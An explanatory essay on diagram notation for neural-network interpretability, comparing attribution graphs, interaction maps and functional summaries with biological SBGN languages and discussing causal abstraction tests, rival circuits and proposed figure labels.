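| Diagram | What it shows | What it hides |
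|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | How much each active neuron contributed to "Austin" | Other cities, inactive neurons, and why attention moved information from "Dallas" to later tokens |
| Interaction map | Which neurons could affect each other, whatever the city | Which neurons were active, what the model answered, and connections through attention |
| Functional summary | The steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin | The separate neurons, the size of their contributions, and the 234 neurons outside the groups |

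The model answers at the end of the prompt, so information about Dallas has to reach the last token through attention. An interaction map made only of virtual weights would leave that step out.

The group names in the summary also leave out much of what the neurons respond to. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One "Say Austin" neuron responds to words that end in "un". The names describe what the neurons seem to do on this prompt, and they may do something different on others.

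### Where the comparison breaks down

An attribution graph records one run of a model. A PD map shows the possible processes its author includes, so in this respect it is closer to an interaction map, which also shows what can happen. For example, a PD map of ERK can show all four forms of the protein even if a particular cell contains only two. The biological equivalent of an attribution graph would be a log of one simulation, with the number of times each reaction happened.

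Features also don't turn into each other. When ERK gains a phosphate, the pool of unphosphorylated ERK loses a molecule. But a "Dallas" feature can stay active while it activates a "Texas" feature, so an attribution graph has no equivalent of PD's consumption and production arcs. Its edges connect features directly, as AF's edges connect activities. An attribution graph is therefore about as detailed as a PD diagram, but its grammar is closer to AF's.

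Unlike SBGN's arcs, these edges carry signed amounts that can be summed. If "say Austin" receives +2 from "Texas", +1.5 from "say a capital" and −0.5 from a feature for another city, its total input is 3. An AF map could show two positive influences and one negative, but a reader couldn't tell whether the total was positive or negative.

AF maps can contain feedback loops, like the one between PPARδ and Twist-1 in brown fat, but attribution graphs can't, because information only moves forward through a model's layers and tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore defines them as acyclic, meaning that no path leads back to where it started. Feedback can still occur across several words, since each word the model generates becomes part of its next input, but a reader would need a graph for each word to see it.

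The most serious difference is that features depend on the method that extracts them, whereas ERK is the same protein whichever notation a biologist uses. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and compared two kinds of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. With a cross-layer transcoder, these collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, so it is less accurate if the original model also works that way.

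They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so "say during" is a label for many narrower features. Larger transcoders tended to split these features further.

The method sometimes affects the apparent algorithm too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show a collection of lookup tables instead, possibly because transcoders break up geometric structures. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which describes a study of how GPT-2 picks a number greater than another, also suggests that transcoders may split up a computation differently from other methods.

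By contrast, the functional summary of the Dallas example stayed much the same. Arora and colleagues used a different model and different units, yet their six groups matched categories that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found. If this holds more widely, researchers will agree more easily on functions than on units, the opposite of SBGN, where biologists can usually agree on the molecules but may draw different activities. However, Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the earlier result, which makes the match weaker evidence.

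Weight-sparse models partly avoid the dependence on method, because their circuits consist of the model's own parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a circuit that closes quoted strings in Python code. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a nonzero weight. A diagram of this circuit is closer to an electronic schematic, because the connections exist whether or not a signal passes through them.

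### The case for separate notations

An arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" can mean three things, and a reader would check each one differently:

| Diagram | Meaning of the arrow | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | "Texas" added 2 to the input of "say Austin" on this prompt | Recalculate the graph for the same prompt |
| Interaction map | "Texas" can add 0.5 to the input of "say Austin" for each unit of its own activity | Find prompts that activate "Texas" and measure its effect |
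| Functional summary | An analyst concluded that the "Texas" group promotes the "say Austin" group | Suppress or replace the whole group |

Suppose an author combines all three in one figure, with identical arrows that lead to a "say Austin" feature. The numbers here are invented:

| Source | Number on the arrow | What the number means | Real contribution on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2.0 | Measured contribution | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 |
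| "Houston" feature | 0.8 | Virtual weight | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| "Say a capital" group | None | Analyst's summary | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |

"Houston" contributed nothing, because the prompt doesn't mention Houston and the feature wasn't active. But a reader who takes both numbers as contributions would think it supplied 0.8 of a total of 2.8, or 29%. The reader would also think that "Texas" has the stronger connection to "say Austin", although its weight is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for "Houston". If they suppressed "Houston" to test the figure, the answer wouldn't change, and they might wrongly conclude that the connection doesn't exist.

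The arrow without a number can mislead them too. It stands for two features, which contribute +1.5 and −0.5. Suppressing the second feature would make "Austin" more likely, although the arrow suggests that both features promote it. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features only if their effects on later nodes have the same sign.

Nobody seems to have counted how many published figures mix arrows like this, but researchers have at least one good reason to mix them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because features for familiar names suppress its "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a researcher who suspects such suppression can add the inactive features to the attribution graph by hand. An arrow from "Michael Jordan" to "can't answer" then shows an effect that happened on this prompt, but an arrow from "can't answer"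 to a refusal can only show what would have happened if that feature had been active, because an inactive feature contributes nothing.

### The case against

Strictly separate languages would also split the explanation in the Michael Jordan example between two figures. The model answered because something stopped it from refusing, and showing this requires both arrows.

Separate notations also make less sense when software can produce all the views from the same data. SBGN's maps don't share an underlying model, but for a neural circuit, software could store the features, their activity on each prompt, the weights between them and the groups that researchers put them in. It could then compute the attribution graph by multiplying each activity by the relevant weight, draw the interaction map from the weights alone, and produce the functional summary by adding up the edges between groups.

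For example, suppose two "Dallas" features each connect to two "Texas" features, with edges of 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3. The summary would have one arrow with a strength of 2.0. A reader who clicked on it could see the four original edges, including the negative one. If an analyst moved a feature to another group, the software could redraw the summary.

Parts of a linked-view system already exist. Ameisen and colleagues' interface lets users group features while keeping the full graph available. Neuronpedia offers a tool for attribution graphs with attention tracing and another for viewing a weight-sparse model. However, these are separate tools and don't provide linked views of one circuit. Linked views would also need different weights for each prompt wherever information passes through attention. They wouldn't help someone reading a printed figure.

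A standard may also come too early. Anthropic's researchers published their attribution graphs in March 2025, and Kamath and colleagues added explanations of attention that July. Those explanations involve pairs of features, so a notation from March that only allowed arrows between single nodes would have needed a new kind of symbol within four months. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe the field as "still in search of the right abstractions", which suggests more such changes are likely.

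ER has precise rules and good drawing software, but it is still largely unused. Its closest counterpart among the three neural diagrams, the interaction map, is also the least practical of them so far because interference fills it with useless connections. A separate notation for interaction maps might therefore have very few users too.

### Testing a summary against the detail

A reader can't tell from a functional summary alone whether the groups do what their names suggest. Causal abstraction offers a formal way to test this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes it as a foundation for explaining what neural networks compute.

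The test compares a network with a simpler model of it, using a rule that converts any state of the network into a state of the summary. A researcher changes something inside the network, lets it run and then summarises the result. They also make the matching change directly in the summary and run that. The summary passes if the two results agree for every permitted change:

*summary of (network after the change) = (summary after the matching change)*

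Suppose a network has two "Texas" features with activities *a* and *b*, and a score for the answer "Austin". An analyst merges the features into one group with activity *G* = *a* + *b* and proposes that the score is 2*G*. On ordinary prompts, the two features always happen to be equally active. The table compares this summary with two networks that could lie behind it:

| Change to the features | *G* | Summary's prediction (2*G*) | Network 1 (2*a* + 2*b*) | Network 2 (3*a* + *b*) |
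|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 2, *b* = 2) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Suppress both (*a* = 0, *b* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Set *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The summary correctly predicts Network 1's behaviour in every row. It also predicts Network 2's behaviour on ordinary prompts and when the researcher suppresses the whole group, but fails when the two features change separately. Researchers usually test supernodes by changing the whole group at once, which wouldn't reveal this fault. The fault would matter to someone who wants to edit a single feature, though not to someone who only wants to predict ordinary behaviour.

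Researchers often take their changes from other prompts. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on a second prompt, record the value of some part, and insert that value into the run on the first prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps for which the summary predicts the right output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure, so a summary can pass partially.

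Swapping California features for Texas features was a similar test, and the summary passed it. But one successful swap doesn't show agreement on every permitted change.

Whether a network passes can depend on which changes are allowed. In the example above, swaps from ordinary prompts would always give *a* and *b* equal values, so even Network 2 would pass. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the question of which changes to allow as part of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

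The same idea applies to SBGN. CaSQ's Boolean version of the MEK and ERK map would fail the test because it leaves out the effect of U0126, even though CaSQ follows its own rules correctly.

### Rival summaries that pass

Passing the test doesn't make a summary the only correct one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes meaningless if the conversion rule can be as complicated as the researcher likes, because under fairly weak assumptions some rule will match any network to any algorithm.

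They demonstrated this on the task from the Mary and John example. With a complicated enough rule, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the rule.

The problem goes away if the rule has to be linear, which roughly means that it can only rescale and add up the network's values. However, a linear rule would miss anything a model stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues think evidence of such storage is growing, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Simple rules therefore seem a sensible default. Functional summaries usually treat a group as active when its features are, a rule simple enough to avoid the worst of the original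 problem.

Even under strict rules, a network can have rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found different circuits for the same task in large language models. They measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges across both. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 10, the overlap is 10 ÷ 190, or about 5%. Someone who saw a diagram of only one circuit would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

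Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with two-step questions like the Dallas one. One asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. The three models tested then answered "Simba". Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never changed an answer in this way.

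Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Fewest neurons that changed the *Lion King* answer | Of the changed questions, those where two non-overlapping subsets each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

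A functional summary could show any of the successful subsets as a box, and it would be true that changing the box changes the answer. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs another test.

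Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group can get the wrong name. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals, such as whether the answer was Paris or Stockholm. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. An analyst might well name the group "Paris", and this result would seem to confirm the name. But swapping in the neurons' values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, so there is no sign that they carry information about Paris. These models are small and the experiments used few questions, but the swap test takes little compute and would work on larger models too.

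Different circuits can be compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats circuits with the same interpretation as different implementations of it, much as two programs can implement the same algorithm. Arora and colleagues' neurons and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' features may be an example. The harder case is a single circuit with several incompatible interpretations, which Méloux and colleagues found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence narrows the options to a set of explanations that fit it, not to a single true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that a false explanation is more likely to fit by chance when there are more candidates, and large models have a great many.

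### One set of symbols with a declared type

A compromise would be to use one set of symbols for all three diagrams and label each figure with its type. Tokens, features, groups, errors and outputs would each have their own shape, and the figure's type would determine what the arrows mean. Unlike the language declaration in SBGN's file format, the label would have to be compulsory, because readers couldn't tell what an arrow meant without it.

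The type alone isn't enough, because two attribution graphs can put different kinds of numbers on their edges. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the number on an edge is the amount one feature adds to another's input. Arora and colleagues instead calculate how much of the model's final score passes along the edge. Suppose a neuron supplies 2 of another neuron's activity of 4, and the second neuron accounts for 6 points of the final score. The first method would label the edge 2, and the second would label it (2 ÷ 4) × 6 = 3.

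A circuit diagram's label should also identify the prompts used to find the circuit. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuits for the same task overlap little when the prompts follow different templates, even in weight-sparse models. A diagram based on one template may therefore not apply to another.

A label for a summary of Arora and colleagues' Dallas example might look like this:

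| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Functional summary |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Prompts | One question about the capital of the state containing Dallas |
| Nodes | MLP neurons, selected and grouped by hand |
| Arrows | Analyst's summary, without amounts |
| Left out | 234 of the 257 neurons found, and the causes of the attention patterns |
| Tests | Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for every group except "State" |
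| Rival summaries | None reported |

Without the entry for tests, the "State" box would look as well supported as the other five. Under "Rival summaries", authors should say whether they looked for any, since "none reported" could mean either that they found none or that they never looked.

This approach could also work for diagrams that mix meanings for good reason. An author who adds "can't answer" to an attribution graph could label its outgoing arrow "possible", so readers would know not to treat it as something that happened. The same label on the "Houston" arrow would have prevented the misreading in the invented figure. If readers overlook the labels, authors could use a different arrowhead for each of the three meanings and still not need three separate grammars.
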